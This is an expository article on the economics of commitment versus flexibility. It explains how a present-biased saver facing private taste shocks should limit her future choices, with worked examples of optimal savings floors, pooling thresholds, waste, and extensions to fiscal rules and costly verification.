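# Commitment versus flexibility: how much to restrict one's own future choices under temptation and uncertainty

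## The problem: foreseeing both temptation and unknown needs

In the economic theory of choice, the problem of commitment versus flexibility is how much a person should restrict her later options when she expects both to be tempted and to learn something she does not yet know. For example, a saver has $10,000 to cover next year's spending and everything after it, and today she can lock part of it in an account until next year is over. She expects that once the year begins, she will want to spend more than she now thinks wise. But the boiler may fail or a parent may fall ill, in which case heavy spending would be right even by her current judgment. Locking money away keeps her from overspending it, but also keeps her from using it in such an emergency.

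In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) asked which set of options she should leave herself. They concluded that the best set treats the neediest cases alike and often amounts to a savings floor, which requires her to save at least a set amount and lets her choose freely above it. Their model combines an older line of thought about temptation with another about unknown needs.

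### Why a plan made today comes undone

*Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz 1955) shows that a person who is free to reconsider a spending plan will generally not keep to it, even if nothing unexpected happens. She will keep to it if she discounts the future at a constant rate, because the importance of 1958 relative to 1957 is then the same whether she looks ahead from 1956 or decides in 1957. Under any other pattern of discounting, the relative weights shift as the dates approach, which can lead her to change the plan. Economists call this dynamic inconsistency.

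The usual model of temptation uses weights that Phelps and Pollak (1968) devised in *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth* to describe one generation's concern for the next. Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, applied the same weights to the successive selves of one person. Enjoyment now has weight 1, enjoyment one period away has weight βδ, enjoyment two periods away has weight βδ², and so on. The factor δ represents ordinary patience. The factor β, between 0 and 1, further reduces the weight on everything that is not happening now, and the size of that reduction, 1 − β, is the person's present bias.

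*Empirical evidence on quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Laibson, 2010) illustrates the effect with two choices put to a lecture audience. The first is between a 15-minute massage now and a 20-minute massage in an hour. The second is between the same two massages, each delayed by a week. Count each minute as one unit of enjoyment, and set β = 0.7 and δ = 1. In the first choice, the massage now is worth 15 and the later one 0.7 × 20 = 14, so the person takes the shorter one. In the second, β discounts both massages because both are in the future. They are worth 10.5 and 14, so she prefers the longer one. After a week, she faces the first choice again and switches to the shorter massage. The same arithmetic explains how a person can resolve each year to start saving the next year.

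According to Strotz, someone who foresees this can either plan only what she will actually carry out or precommit by closing off options or attaching a penalty to them. As evidence of precommitment, he cited the Christmas Clubs of his day, savings schemes whose low returns were hard to justify on other grounds, and his own decision to take his salary in twelve instalments when he could have taken it in nine and earned the interest. Laibson added illiquid assets in general, including pensions, houses and anything else slow or costly to turn into cash. By his count, these made up over two-thirds of the $28.5 trillion in domestic assets that American households held at the end of 1994. That figure shows how much scope people have for commitment, but it is weak evidence that they want it because, as Laibson noted, they also hold such assets for their returns and for diversification.

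Strotz was puzzled that people do not precommit more. He attributed this to uncertainty about future tastes and opportunities, which makes people willing to give something up to keep their options open. He considered this uncertainty "of overwhelming importance" but left it out of his mathematics to keep the analysis clear.

### Larger menus and smaller menus

In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, Kreps (1979) developed a theory of the value of keeping options open. He studied how a person ranks menus, sets of options from which she will later pick one. He assumed that adding options never makes a menu worse for her, and he allowed the union of two menus to be strictly better than either alone. If she were sure of her future tastes, the union could not be strictly better than both menus, because each menu would be worth only as much as its best item. Kreps proved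 that a person with such rankings ranks menus as if she were uncertain about her future tastes and expected to pick the best item once she knew them. The saver who would rather have "spend $4,000 or spend $6,000" than either amount on its own ranks menus this way.

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, started from the opposite observation. Their diner prefers, in the morning, a vegetarian lunch to a hamburger, and knows that at noon she will crave the hamburger. She may therefore rank the menu with only the vegetarian dish above the menu with both, even if she would resist the hamburger, because resisting is unpleasant. They value a menu as

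max (u + v) − max v,

where u measures how good an item is when nothing else is on offer, v measures how tempting it is, and each maximum runs over the items on the menu. Let the vegetarian dish have u = 10 and v = 0, and the hamburger u = 4 and v = 3. The vegetarian menu is worth 10 and the hamburger menu 4. With both on offer she still orders the vegetarian dish, since 10 exceeds 7, but the craving costs her 3 and the menu is worth 7. If the hamburger's temptation rises to 8 she gives in, and the larger menu is worth no more than the hamburger alone.

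The two theories have conflicting axioms. Gul and Pesendorfer assume that if menu A is at least as good as menu B, their union ranks between the two, so adding B to A can never help. Kreps assumes that adding options never makes a menu worse. Anyone who satisfies both assumptions must be indifferent to the addition. She is the textbook chooser, who judges every menu by its best item and feels neither temptation nor doubt. In the working-paper version of *Commitment Vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2003) called one theory the "antithesis" of the other. To model a person who wants both commitment and flexibility, they needed a wider class of preferences, which Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001) had supplied in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* by extending Kreps's analysis.

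If the saver fears only temptation and knows exactly what she will need, she should settle next year's spending today and remove every other choice. If she fears only surprises, she shouldn't lock any money away. Neither approach helps much if she expects both temptation and surprises.

### The model

The saver has total resources y, spends c in the first of two periods and keeps k for the second, with c + k ≤ y and an interest rate of zero. The inequality allows rules that waste some of the money, for example through a penalty that nobody receives.

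Before the first period, self-0 sets the rule. Then a taste shock θ arrives, a number that raises the value of spending now. It comes from a known distribution with an average of 1. Self-1, the same person at the moment of spending, sees θ and chooses from whatever options remain so as to maximise

θU(c) + βW(k).

Self-0 judges the result by the expected value of

θU(c) + W(k).

U and W are ordinary utility functions, so more money is better but each further dollar adds less. The selves disagree only about β; both give full weight to θ, and so to a need such as a failed boiler. Self-0 knows how self-1 picks and chooses the set of pairs (c, k) from which self-1 will pick.

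The model thus assumes that self-0's preferences should prevail. Strotz was less sure that anyone could favor one self over the others. He compared a person over time to a succession of different individuals and doubted that "consumer sovereignty" had any meaning among them.

Suppose, for example, that U and W are both the natural logarithm, β = 0.6, and θ is 0.6 in an ordinary year and 1.4 in a bad one, with each equally likely. The first best is what self-0 would choose if everyone could verify the shock.

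| Rule | Spending in an ordinary year | Spending in a bad year | Loss to self-0, as a share of the $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First best | $3,750 | $5,833 | none |
| One fixed plan | $5,000 | $5,000 | about 2% |
| Free choice | $5,000 | $7,000 | about 3% |

A fixed plan does not adjust to the boiler. Under free choice, self-1 responds to it but overspends in both kinds of year. With β = 0.8 the ranking reverses, because free choice loses only about 0.6% while the fixed plan still loses 2%.

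### Why the need has to be private

If a bank could verify the shock, the saver would have no dilemma. She would sign a contract today that released $3,750 in an ordinary year and $5,833 on proof of a bad one, and temptation could not change the amount. Amador and colleagues therefore assume that only self-1 observes θ, so the contract has to rely on her report. In the example, self-1 has θ = β = 0.6 in an ordinary year, so she weights the two periods equally and prefers the split closest to half and half. Of the two bundles on offer, that is the one meant for bad years, and she will claim a bad year to get it.

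If β were above roughly 0.65 in the example, the gap between the two bundles would be wide enough to deter self-1 from exaggerating her need. But Amador and colleagues point out that this requires a clear jump between one level of need and the next. When needs vary continuously, a slightly exaggerated claim always gets self-1 slightly more to spend, so she will always make it.

The shock can come from income as well as taste. Suppose the saver receives income q in the first period that outsiders cannot see, and her utility is exponential, −e^(−c). If she spends q plus c from her visible funds, her utility is −e^(−c−q), which equals e^(−q) times −e^(−c). A low q therefore has the same effect as a high θ. This equivalence is exact only for exponential utility, but health and employment shocks would also make flexibility valuable.

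The budget c + k ≤ y must also hold separately for each value of θ. An insurance scheme would need the budget to balance only on average, because it would take a little from people who have ordinary years and pay it to people who have bad ones. Amador and colleagues exclude such transfers and concede that this makes the model less general. They wanted to study commitment, the removal of options from a given budget, apart from insurance and redistribution. They also observed that a person may have access to an illiquid account but not to insurance for her private needs. This seems right for most of these needs, because insurers do not sell cover against a strong and unverifiable reason to spend. Their last reason was that in some other uses of the model there is nobody to transfer resources to.

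### A principal and a better-informed agent

Once self-0 and self-1 have different aims and different information, they can be treated as two people: a principal who sets the limits, and an agent who knows more and wants something slightly different. Economists have studied this situation since Bengt Holmström's 1977 work on managers, which includes *On The Theory of Delegation*. An owner cannot pay the manager to be candid, so she decides which actions to permit. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) describes the same tension in spending limits, deficit ceilings and tariff agreements: central control wastes what the agent knows, while full discretion exposes the principal to the agent's bias.

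The classical case has a simple solution, which *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) restates. The right action is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, the agent always wants an action higher than the right one by a fixed amount μ, and the principal's loss is the square of the error. If μ is at most one half, the best rule lets the agent choose freely up to a ceiling of 1 − μ. If μ is larger, the best rule ignores the agent and sets the action at 1/2. With μ = 0.1, the ceiling is 0.9 and the average loss is about 0.0087, compared with 0.01 under full discretion and 0.083 under none. In this example, most of the benefit comes from letting the agent choose, and the ceiling adds a modest improvement.

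The saver's problem is harder than this one. She and self-1 disagree about proportions, so the gap between what they want isn't fixed. Her rule also governs two quantities, c and k, because it may waste money.

### Governments and schoolchildren

The two parties in the model need not be the same person, so Amador and colleagues could also apply it to constitutions. Public spending g and private consumption c must satisfy g + c ≤ y. Citizens value the outcome at θU(g) + W(c), where θ is the current social value of public services, which only the government observes. The government likes spending more than citizens do and maximises θU(g)/β + W(c). Multiplying this by β gives θU(g) + βW(c), which is self-1's objective. The floor under savings becomes a cap on public spending, which is optimal under the same conditions. The ban on transfers seems natural in this setting.

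The same model applies to a minimum-schooling law. A child divides a unit of time between leisure l and schooling s to maximise θU(l) + βW(s), while a parent or legislature wants her to maximise θU(l) + W(s). Only the child knows θ, which reflects how much she values leisure on a given day. A minimum amount of schooling corresponds to the savings floor, and the child is free to do more. This case depends more heavily on the assumption that there are no transfers, because a parent can pay a child to study. Amador and colleagues conjectured that if the model included a good that could be used for payment, the best policy would include some monetary reward for schooling.

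## How the best savings floor is found

Self-1 with taste shock θ maximises θU(c) + βW(k). Dividing by β doesn't change her choice and gives (θ/β)U(c) + W(k), which self-0 would maximise if the shock were larger, at θ/β. If β = 0.8, for example, a shock of 1 leads self-1 to spend what self-0 would want her to spend after a shock of 1.25. The best rule depends on which of these larger shocks could actually occur.

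### Why the rule pools the neediest cases

Suppose that shocks vary continuously up to a highest possible value θ̄, say 1.5. If the shock is at most βθ̄, here 1.2, self-1 wants to spend an amount that self-0 would allow for some possible shock. Amador and colleagues say that types in this range "can make a case for their preferences". Types above βθ̄ cannot, because a person with a shock of 1.3, for example, wants to spend what self-0 would allow for a shock of 1.625, which never occurs.

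Self-0 gains nothing by letting the types above βθ̄ choose different amounts. To separate them, she would have to offer options with more spending than the type at βθ̄ picks. That type has the same preferences as self-0 at the highest possible need. If that type turns down the extra spending because it leaves too little for later consumption, self-0 would turn it down too, whatever the shock. Self-0 can therefore delete those options. The types above βθ̄ then move to the nearest remaining bundle, which leaves each of them at least as well off by self-0's standard.

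The pooling also extends below βθ̄. Everyone chooses from the same menu, so an option with extra spending that just attracts type t also attracts every type above t. Type t is willing to pay for it as if her need were t/β. Self-0, however, has to value it at the average need of all the people who would take it, which is E[θ | θ ≥ t]. She should remove the option if

t/β > E[θ | θ ≥ t].

At t = βθ̄, t/β equals θ̄, which is higher than the average of the types between βθ̄ and θ̄. The inequality is therefore strict at that point and still holds for cut-offs somewhat below it. The threshold θp is the lowest type for which t/β is at least the average of the types above t at every cut-off t from θp upwards. The best rule gives everyone from θp upwards the same bundle.

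Amador and colleagues write this condition as an integral. With F the distribution function of the shocks, f its density and

G(θ) = F(θ) + (1 − β)θf(θ),

they define θp as the lowest value such that the integral of 1 − G from t to θ̄ is zero or negative for every t ≥ θp. Integrating by parts shows that the two versions agree, because the integral equals (1 − F(t)) × (βE[θ | θ ≥ t] − t).

The argument doesn't depend on what the rule offers people with smaller needs, so the pooling result holds for any continuous distribution with an upper bound, even when the rest of the best rule is complicated. The result also depends little on the form of the utility function. Amador and colleagues extend it to cases where enjoyment of spending now depends on the amount saved. They require that a higher shock makes both selves keener to spend, and that self-1 at some shock below the highest is keener to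 spend than self-0 is at the highest.

### Where the threshold lies

If θp falls strictly between the lowest and the highest shock, it satisfies

θp/β = E[θ | θ ≥ θp].

The same equation can be derived by asking how high to set the floor. If the floor is lowered by one dollar, people who were saving more than the minimum do not change how much they save. Each person at the floor spends the dollar now, which for self-0 means an average gain of E[θ | θ ≥ θp] × U′(c) and a loss of W′(k), where U′ and W′ are the values of one more dollar now and later. At the best floor, the gain equals the loss. The threshold type would choose exactly the floor if left alone, so for her θpU′(c) = βW′(k). Combining the two conditions gives the equation.

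The pooled bundle is what self-0 would choose for a person whose need is the average among those at the floor, so it is too generous for some of them and too strict for others. *Fiscal Rules and Discretion in a World Economy* (Halac and Yared, 2015) describes the equivalent limit on a government's deficit. At the limit, governments with relatively low shocks still borrow too much and those with high shocks borrow too little. The best limit sets the average distortion to zero.

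### A worked example

Let U and W both be the natural logarithm, let β = 0.8, and let θ be equally likely to take any value between 0.5 and 1.5. Total wealth is 1, shown in the tables as $10,000. The best rule under this distribution is a savings floor alone, because the density is flat and so satisfies the condition that Amador and colleagues call Assumption A.

The average shock among types from θp upwards is (θp + 1.5)/2. The threshold condition becomes

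θp/0.8 = (θp + 1.5)/2,

which gives θp = 1. Left alone, a person with shock θ spends the share θ/(θ + 0.8) of her wealth. The threshold type spends 1/1.8 = 5/9, so the floor is 4/9 of wealth, or $4,444. As a check, the average shock among those at the floor is 1.25, and self-0's ideal spending for that shock is 1.25/2.25, again 5/9.

| Taste shock θ | Self-0's ideal spending | Spending under free choice | Spending under the floor |
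|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $3,333 | $3,846 | $3,846 |
| 0.75 | $4,286 | $4,839 | $4,839 |
| 1 | $5,000 | $5,556 | $5,556 |
| 1.25 | $5,556 | $6,098 | $5,556 |
| 1.5 | $6,000 | $6,522 | $5,556 |

Half of all types save exactly the floor amount. The floor does not reduce overspending by people with smaller needs, who still spend about $500 more than self-0 would like. It also makes the neediest person spend $444 less than her ideal. With free choice she would have spent $522 more than her ideal, so the floor makes her error slightly smaller and reverses its direction.

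Each rule's value is self-0's utility averaged over all shocks. The average shock is 1, so a 1% increase in wealth raises expected utility by about 0.02. Dividing a utility gap by 2 therefore gives roughly the equivalent share of wealth.

| Rule | Self-0's expected utility | Loss compared with the first best, as a share of wealth |
|---|---|---|
| First best | −1.3645 | none |
| Floor of 4/9 | −1.3717 | 0.36% |
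| Full flexibility | −1.3766 | 0.61% |
| Full commitment (everyone saves 1/2) | −1.3863 | 1.09% |

The floor is worth about 0.25% of wealth more than full flexibility, or $25 on $10,000. This recovers about two-fifths of the loss under full flexibility. The rest is lost because the shock cannot be verified.

### Stronger temptation raises the floor

For the same distribution and any β between 0.5 and 1, the threshold is 1.5β/(2 − β) and the floor is (2 − β)/(3.5 − β).

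| β | Threshold type θp | Floor, as a share of wealth | Share of types at the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.400 | none |
| 0.9 | 1.23 | 0.423 | 27% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.444 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 0.81 | 0.464 | 69% |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.483 | 86% |
| 0.5 or less | 0.5 | 0.500 | all |

Amador and colleagues prove that, in general, the threshold falls and the floor rises as β falls. The pooled bundle is always self-0's ideal for the average person at the floor. When temptation is stronger, people with smaller needs join the pool, which lowers the average need, so self-0 wants the group to save more.

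In this example, the floor rises only from 40% to 50% of wealth as the share of people it constrains goes from none to all. It stops rising once β falls to 0.5. At that point everyone is in the pool, the average need is 1, and self-0's ideal for that need is to save half, so stronger temptation gives her no reason to set a higher floor.

The floor's advantage over each alternative also depends on β. At β = 0.8, the floor beats full flexibility by 0.25% of wealth and full commitment by 0.73%. At β = 0.6, where temptation is stronger, it beats full flexibility by about 2.2% and full commitment by only about 0.13%. In this example, a strongly tempted saver who can't work out the best floor would therefore lose little by choosing full commitment.

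These calculations take the interest rate as given, which is reasonable for one saver but less so for a group large enough to move the market. Halac and Yared modelled many governments that borrow from and lend to one another, so that tighter deficit limits everywhere reduce borrowing and push the interest rate down. When the bias towards spending is small, limits the governments choose jointly should be tighter than those each would choose alone, because a lower rate helps the countries that need to borrow most. When the bias is large, the joint limits should be looser, because a low rate encourages every biased government to borrow, and no single government considers how its own restraint helps lower the rate.

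### Two accounts

The saver can put the floor into practice with two accounts, without a law or a contract that refers to her needs. Before the first period she divides her wealth between a liquid account, which she can spend at any time, and an illiquid one, which stays closed until the second period. Both pay the same return. In the example she puts $5,556 in the liquid account and $4,444 in the illiquid one. If her shock is 0.5, she spends $3,846 from the liquid account and carries the remaining $1,710 or so into the second period. If it is 1 or more, she empties the liquid account. She must not be able to borrow against the illiquid account, since the loan would undo the floor.

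*Optimal Illiquidity* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2023) restates the 2006 result in terms of accounts with different penalties on early withdrawals. A person who takes out $100 at a 10% penalty receives $90. The floor corresponds to one account with no penalty and one with a 100% penalty. No account with a penalty in between is needed when a floor alone is optimal and the rule cannot move money from one person to another.

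Amador and colleagues also show that the results hold for any finite number of periods if each period's shock is drawn independently from the same distribution. Each period then poses a problem like the two-period one. Laibson had studied the commitment that an illiquid asset provides but had not asked whether another device would do better, and under Assumption A no other device does.

### When self-1 can resist at a cost

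So far self-1 has simply given in. In the second version of the model she can hold back at a cost, like Gul and Pesendorfer's diner. Amador and colleagues took their formula from Krusell, Kuruşçu and Smith. It values a set of options C at

P(C) = E[ max {θU(c) + W(k) + φ(θU(c) + βW(k))} − φ max {θU(c) + βW(k)} ],

where each maximum runs over the pairs (c, k) in C. The first maximum picks out what the person actually does, a compromise between her considered view and her temptation. The second picks out the most tempting option on offer. The cost of self-control is φ times the amount by which her actual choice falls short of that option in tempting value. As φ grows without limit, resistance becomes too costly to attempt and the formula converges to the original model.

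Collecting terms in the first maximum shows that the person behaves as if her β were

β̂ = (1 + βφ)/(1 + φ),

which lies between β and 1. With β = 0.8 and φ = 1 it is 0.9, so she overspends by about half as much as before.

The best rule still pools everyone above some threshold, and a floor alone is still the best rule when the distribution meets a condition similar to Assumption A. Both results hold even if β and φ are uncertain. When β and φ are known, the new condition is no harder to meet than requiring G to be nondecreasing over the relevant range. Amador and colleagues conclude that self-control strengthens the case for a simple floor.

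The floor rises with the strength of temptation, as before, and also with φ. Amador and colleagues say in their main text that lower self-control costs raise the floor, but their proof shows the opposite. The proof's result is also the intuitive one, since a person who can easily resist temptation has less use for a rule. With the uniform distribution and β = 0.8, the best floor is 43.2% of wealth at φ = 1 and 43.9% at φ = 3, and it approaches the original 44.4% as φ grows.

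In this version a floor can also help someone whose choice it does not change, whereas in the original model such a rule is worth nothing to her. At φ = 1 the floor of 43.2% constrains the choices of people with shocks above about 1.18, but it removes the most tempting option for everyone with a shock above about 1.05. People between these two values, 13% of the total, would have saved more than the minimum anyway. They gain because they no longer have to resist the options the floor removes.

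### When there is no highest need

The pooling argument started from a highest possible shock, above which no one could justify her spending. Some distributions have no maximum, including the Pareto distribution that Amador and colleagues consider. In that distribution, the probability of a shock above θ is (b/θ)^α, where b is the lowest possible shock. A smaller α makes very large shocks more common.

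For this distribution, if α exceeds 1, the average need among types above any cut-off t is α/(α − 1) times t. Type t acts as if her need were t/β. Both are fixed multiples of t, so whichever is larger at one cut-off is larger at every cut-off. Self-0 should therefore pool everyone on a single plan if α is at least 1/(1 − β), and otherwise leave self-1 completely free.

With β = 0.8, the dividing line is α = 5. At α = 3, people above any cut-off have an average need of 1.5 times the cut-off, while the person at the cut-off inflates her need by a factor of only 1.25, so any floor would on average be too strict for the people it constrains.

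The unbounded case is relevant even though no real need is infinite, because an upper bound on shocks in the model amounts to assuming that even a completely free self-1 would never run second-period consumption down towards zero. Restoring the bound restores the pooling, but it may matter very little. If β = 0.8 and shocks follow a Pareto distribution with α = 3, cut off at ten times the lowest shock, the threshold condition puts θp at about 56% of the maximum, and only about one person in 200 has a shock that large. The best rule still contains a floor, as the theorem requires, but it is almost the same as full flexibility.

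The saver therefore needs to know a good deal about rare, extreme needs to set the rule. When β = 0.8, Pareto distributions with α = 4 and α = 6 call for opposite policies, even though both have an average shock of 1. Jia studied a principal who knows only the average, in a simpler delegation model with a fixed bias. The principal judges each rule by how it performs under the worst distribution with that average. Her best policy is to draw a cap at random, announce it and let the agent choose freely below it. This guarantees her strictly more than any fixed cap, because every fixed cap performs especially badly under some distribution. If she knew the distribution, a random cap could not beat the best fixed one.

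## When a savings floor is enough, and when it is not

The pooling result fixes what the best rule does from θp upwards. Below θp, a savings floor lets everyone choose freely, but self-0 could also forbid some of the amounts above the floor or attach penalties to them. Amador, Werning and Angeletos proved that she should do neither if the distribution of shocks satisfies Assumption A, and that no floor is the best rule if it does not. The assumption is that

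G(θ) = F(θ) + (1 − β)θf(θ)

never decreases as θ rises to θp. F(θ) itself cannot fall, so the condition fails only where the density f drops steeply. If f is differentiable, the condition is equivalent to

θf′(θ)/f(θ) ≥ −(2 − β)/(1 − β).

The left side is an elasticity, the percentage change in the density when the shock rises by 1%. At β = 0.8 the bound is −6, so the density may fall by up to 6% for each 1% rise in the shock. At β = 0.5 it may fall by at most 3%.

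Any flat or rising density satisfies the condition. An exponential distribution with a mean of 1, cut off at some very high shock, also satisfies it. Its elasticity at θ is −θ, and the threshold θp is just under 4 when β = 0.8, so the elasticity stays above −4 in the relevant range, well above the limit of −6. The condition tends to fail when most years are similar and emergencies form a separate cluster, because the density then falls steeply between the two.

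The bound falls without limit as β approaches 1, so almost any distribution satisfies it when temptation is mild. Amador and colleagues conclude that simple floors are especially likely to be optimal when temptation is modest. The floor also matters least then, because θp approaches the highest shock and the floor constrains hardly anyone.

An outsider who already knows β and the utility functions could in principle check the condition by inferring the distribution of shocks from what people spend when they choose freely. But Amador and colleagues note that θ may also represent how strongly the saver feels in advance about different situations. The outsider could not infer that from her later behaviour and would have to ask her.

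### How the proof works

Amador and colleagues first rewrite the problem in terms of each type's utility in each period, which makes the objective linear and the set of feasible rules convex. A candidate rule is then optimal if there are non-negative weights, one on each type's budget, under which no small change to the rule is an improvement. These weights are Lagrange multipliers, and each measures how much self-0 would gain if that type's budget were slightly larger.

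They then take the floor as the candidate solution and derive the weights it requires. For types who choose freely, the weights from the lowest shock up to θ must sum to G(θ). For θ at or above θp, that sum must equal 1. Because the weights are non-negative, their sum cannot fall as θ rises, so G must not fall before θp. At θp the sum jumps from G(θp) to 1, and the definition of θp guarantees that this jump is not downward.

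If G falls over some range, the weights there are negative, so self-0 would gain by giving those types fewer choices. Changing the height of the floor does not help. A looser floor leaves the same range free, and a floor strict enough to pool the whole range would pool people below θp, even though the definition of θp implies that some of them should have more room.

### Removing options above the floor

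If self-0 keeps the floor but forbids a band of savings levels above it, people who would have chosen a level in the band move to one of its edges. Those with smaller needs move to the upper edge and spend less, which is an improvement because everyone who chooses freely overspends. Those with larger needs move to the lower edge and spend more, which makes their overspending worse.

If the density is flat, the two groups are about the same size and these effects roughly cancel, but self-0 is still worse off because spending matches needs less closely. Removing the band therefore helps only if people with the smaller needs outnumber the others by enough to make up for that loss, which happens where the density falls steeply. The fall has to be steeper when β is close to 1, because moving someone to lower spending then brings little benefit. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Supplement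 to "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, call removing the band "drilling". They prove that it improves on the floor wherever the condition fails throughout the band, and never helps if the condition holds.

The gain can be large. The saver in the earlier example has $10,000, logarithmic utility and β = 0.6. The shock is 0.6 in an ordinary year and 1.4 in a bad one, and the two are equally likely.

| Rule | Spending in an ordinary year | Spending in a bad year | Loss to self-0, as a share of wealth |
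|---|---|---|---|
| First best | $3,750 | $5,833 | none |
| Best floor (save at least $4,167) | $5,000 | $5,833 | 1.3% |
| Spend either $4,000 or $6,000 | $4,000 | $6,000 | 0.09% |

The savings floor has no effect in an ordinary year, because self-1 can still spend the $5,000 she prefers. The last rule prevents this by excluding amounts between $4,000 and $6,000. She is indifferent between those two amounts, and would strictly prefer $4,000 if the larger amount were slightly higher. Excluding the amounts in between eliminates more than nine-tenths of the loss that remains under the best floor.

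Jia gives a similar example in the delegation model with a fixed bias. The agent's ideal action is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1, and the principal's is always 0.1 lower. If the principal allows only 0.4 and 0.9, she gets her ideal action in both cases, while the best cap produces an average loss of 0.005. The two-action rule still beats every cap when the shocks follow a smooth density that is positive everywhere but concentrated around the two points, so the result does not depend on there being only two possible shocks.

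### Two shocks, and whether to waste money

With two shocks, θl and θh, the best rule depends on how β compares with two cut-offs, which are about 0.65 and 0.43 in the saver's example.

When β is above the higher cut-off, the first best works, since self-1 has no reason to exaggerate. Between the cut-offs, self-0 should still offer two bundles, but each must allow more spending than the first best does. The rule with $4,000 and $6,000 is the best for β = 0.6. Below the lower cut-off, which equals θl/θh, self-0 should offer a single bundle. In an ordinary year self-1 acts as if her need were θl/β, which is larger than θh, so she wants to spend more than self-0 would allow even in a bad year.

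Ambrus and Egorov (2013), in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, showed that self-0 sometimes needs to waste money in these cases, contrary to another claim by Amador and colleagues.

The original argument for the middle case starts with a high-need bundle that leaves some money unused. Self-0 can raise spending and cut savings in that bundle by amounts that leave it equally attractive to a low-need self-1. This uses some of the leftover money and, because θh is larger than θl/β, makes a high-need person better off by self-0's standard. Self-0 can repeat the change until no money is left over. But each step cuts second-period consumption, and if that reaches zero first, the changes must stop with some money still unused.

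For example, suppose utility is the square root of consumption in both periods, the shocks are 0.1 and 10, and β = 1/20. The saver has $10,000, and the high need arises one time in twenty. When her need is low, self-0 wants her to spend only about $99 in the first period, but self-1 acts as if her need were 0.1 × 20 = 2 and would spend $8,000.

Without waste, the best high-need bundle is to spend the entire $10,000 and save nothing. With amounts written as fractions of total wealth, a low-need self-1 values this bundle at 2√1 + √0 = 2. The low-need bundle must be worth at least as much to her, and the bundle that achieves this with the least spending now is $3,600 now and $6,400 later, since 2√0.36 + √0.64 = 2. But $3,600 is still far more than self-0 wants her to spend now.

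To reduce it, self-0 has to make the high-need bundle less attractive to someone who does not need it. That bundle has no savings left to cut, so she can only cut the spending, and the money she cuts is wasted. The best high-need bundle is then about $7,960 to spend, with $2,040 destroyed. This lets her reduce low-need spending to about $1,973. Her expected utility rises from 1.317 to 1.339, equivalent to 3.4% more wealth. The gain depends heavily on how often the high need occurs. If the frequency is one in eleven, which makes the average shock 1, the gain is only about 0.01% of wealth, and at frequencies above roughly 9.4% there is no gain.

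In Ambrus and Egorov (2012), *Commitment-Flexibility Trade-Off and Withdrawal Penalties*, the waste is a withdrawal penalty. In the example above, the saver can close her account in an emergency but loses about a fifth of the balance. Ambrus and Egorov also show that every utility function that fits the original framework has some range of parameters for which waste is optimal, so the result does not depend on unusual preferences.

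The correction also affects the case of continuous shocks. The best rule still pools everyone above some threshold, but the pooled bundle may waste money, whereas the 2006 paper had said that it need not. The theorem about floors under Assumption A still holds. Its proof shows that a floor is best even without a lower limit on the later consumption of people with high needs, so adding that limit cannot change the answer. The logarithmic examples also still hold, because logarithmic utility always leaves some later consumption to cut.

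### Waste in the middle

Amador and colleagues had themselves found that waste can make self-0 better off when there are three possible shocks. In their case, a low-need self-1 is tempted to claim a middle need, and self-0 can discourage her by making the bundle for middle needs wasteful. If middle needs are rare, this waste seldom occurs.

The supplement by Amador and colleagues gives three conditions under which waste is optimal if the middle shock is sufficiently rare. First, the low and middle shocks must be close enough that β is less than θl/θm. Second, the low and high shocks must be far enough apart that, if they were the only two, their first-best bundles would deter self-1 from exaggerating her need. Third, the whole budget must exceed the cost of the bundle that a low-need self-1 likes exactly as much as her own first-best bundle and a middle-need self-1 likes exactly as much as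 the high-need first-best bundle.

Waste can also occur when the second requirement fails, but the amounts are tiny in their numerical example. It has shocks of 0.8, 1 and 1.6, β = 0.7 and utility of −1/c, with the low shock 0.7 times as likely as the high one. If the middle shock has a probability of 10%, the best rule wastes about 0.1% of the resources of people who receive that shock.

Three isolated shocks are the limiting case of a density with three narrow peaks. Once the peaks are narrow enough, the density violates Assumption A, so waste in the middle is still possible with continuous shocks when the assumption fails.

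### Needs that someone can check at a cost

Real savings rules often include exceptions. Many pension plans waive the early-withdrawal penalty for people who can document special circumstances. Halac and Yared (2020), in *Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification*, added a costly but accurate check to the delegation problem. If the check is cheap enough, the best rule is a threshold with an escape clause. The saver can choose any savings level at or above the floor, or prove a large need and receive the amount self-0 considers right for it.

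Checking everyone is never optimal, however low the cost. The working-paper version, Halac and Yared (2016), *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, explains that it is better to hold people with small needs to a low amount than to check them. When checks cost more, it can be best to check only people with intermediate needs and let those with the greatest needs spend without proof. This requires fewer checks, but the unchecked amount has to be so high that people with intermediate needs would rather be checked than claim it. The rule may also have to give people who pass the check more than self-0 thinks right. If she cannot commit to such amounts, the escape clause is the best rule whenever checking is worthwhile at all.

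### When this year's need predicts next year's

A floor is the best rule over many periods when each period's shock is independent of the last. If the shocks are related, a contract can use what happens later to discipline spending now. Bond and Sigurdsson (2018), in *Commitment Contracts*, asked when such a contract can achieve everything self-0 wants, with full commitment and full flexibility. The main requirement, which they call preference reversal, is that high desired consumption today goes with a low value of extra money in the future. For example, a saver who replaces her boiler this year is unlikely to need another one next year. The contract can then respond to high spending today by giving a later self options that she will misuse only if the earlier claim of need was false. Self-1 dislikes later overspending as much as self-0 does, so this deters her from making a false claim.

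Other needs persist, such as the cost of a long illness. Halac and Yared (2014), in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Persistent Shocks*, studied a government whose spending needs are high or low and tend to stay that way. The best rule loosens next year's limits if the government spends heavily this year. A government with low needs today expects low needs next year, when loose limits would do the most harm, so the threat of looser limits deters it more than it deters a government with high needs. If needs were independent from year to year, looser limits would harm both equally, and the threat could not be used to tell them apart.

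The resulting limits depend on the whole history of shocks. A high shock weakens later discipline and a low one restores it. After a run of high shocks, large and small distortions alternate, and the government can reach the maximum possible debt. The rule also requires each government to accept limits that it would prefer to rewrite before the year's shock arrives. If governments can rewrite them, their best option is a simple debt limit based on current debt and the previous shock.

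### When the distribution is unknown

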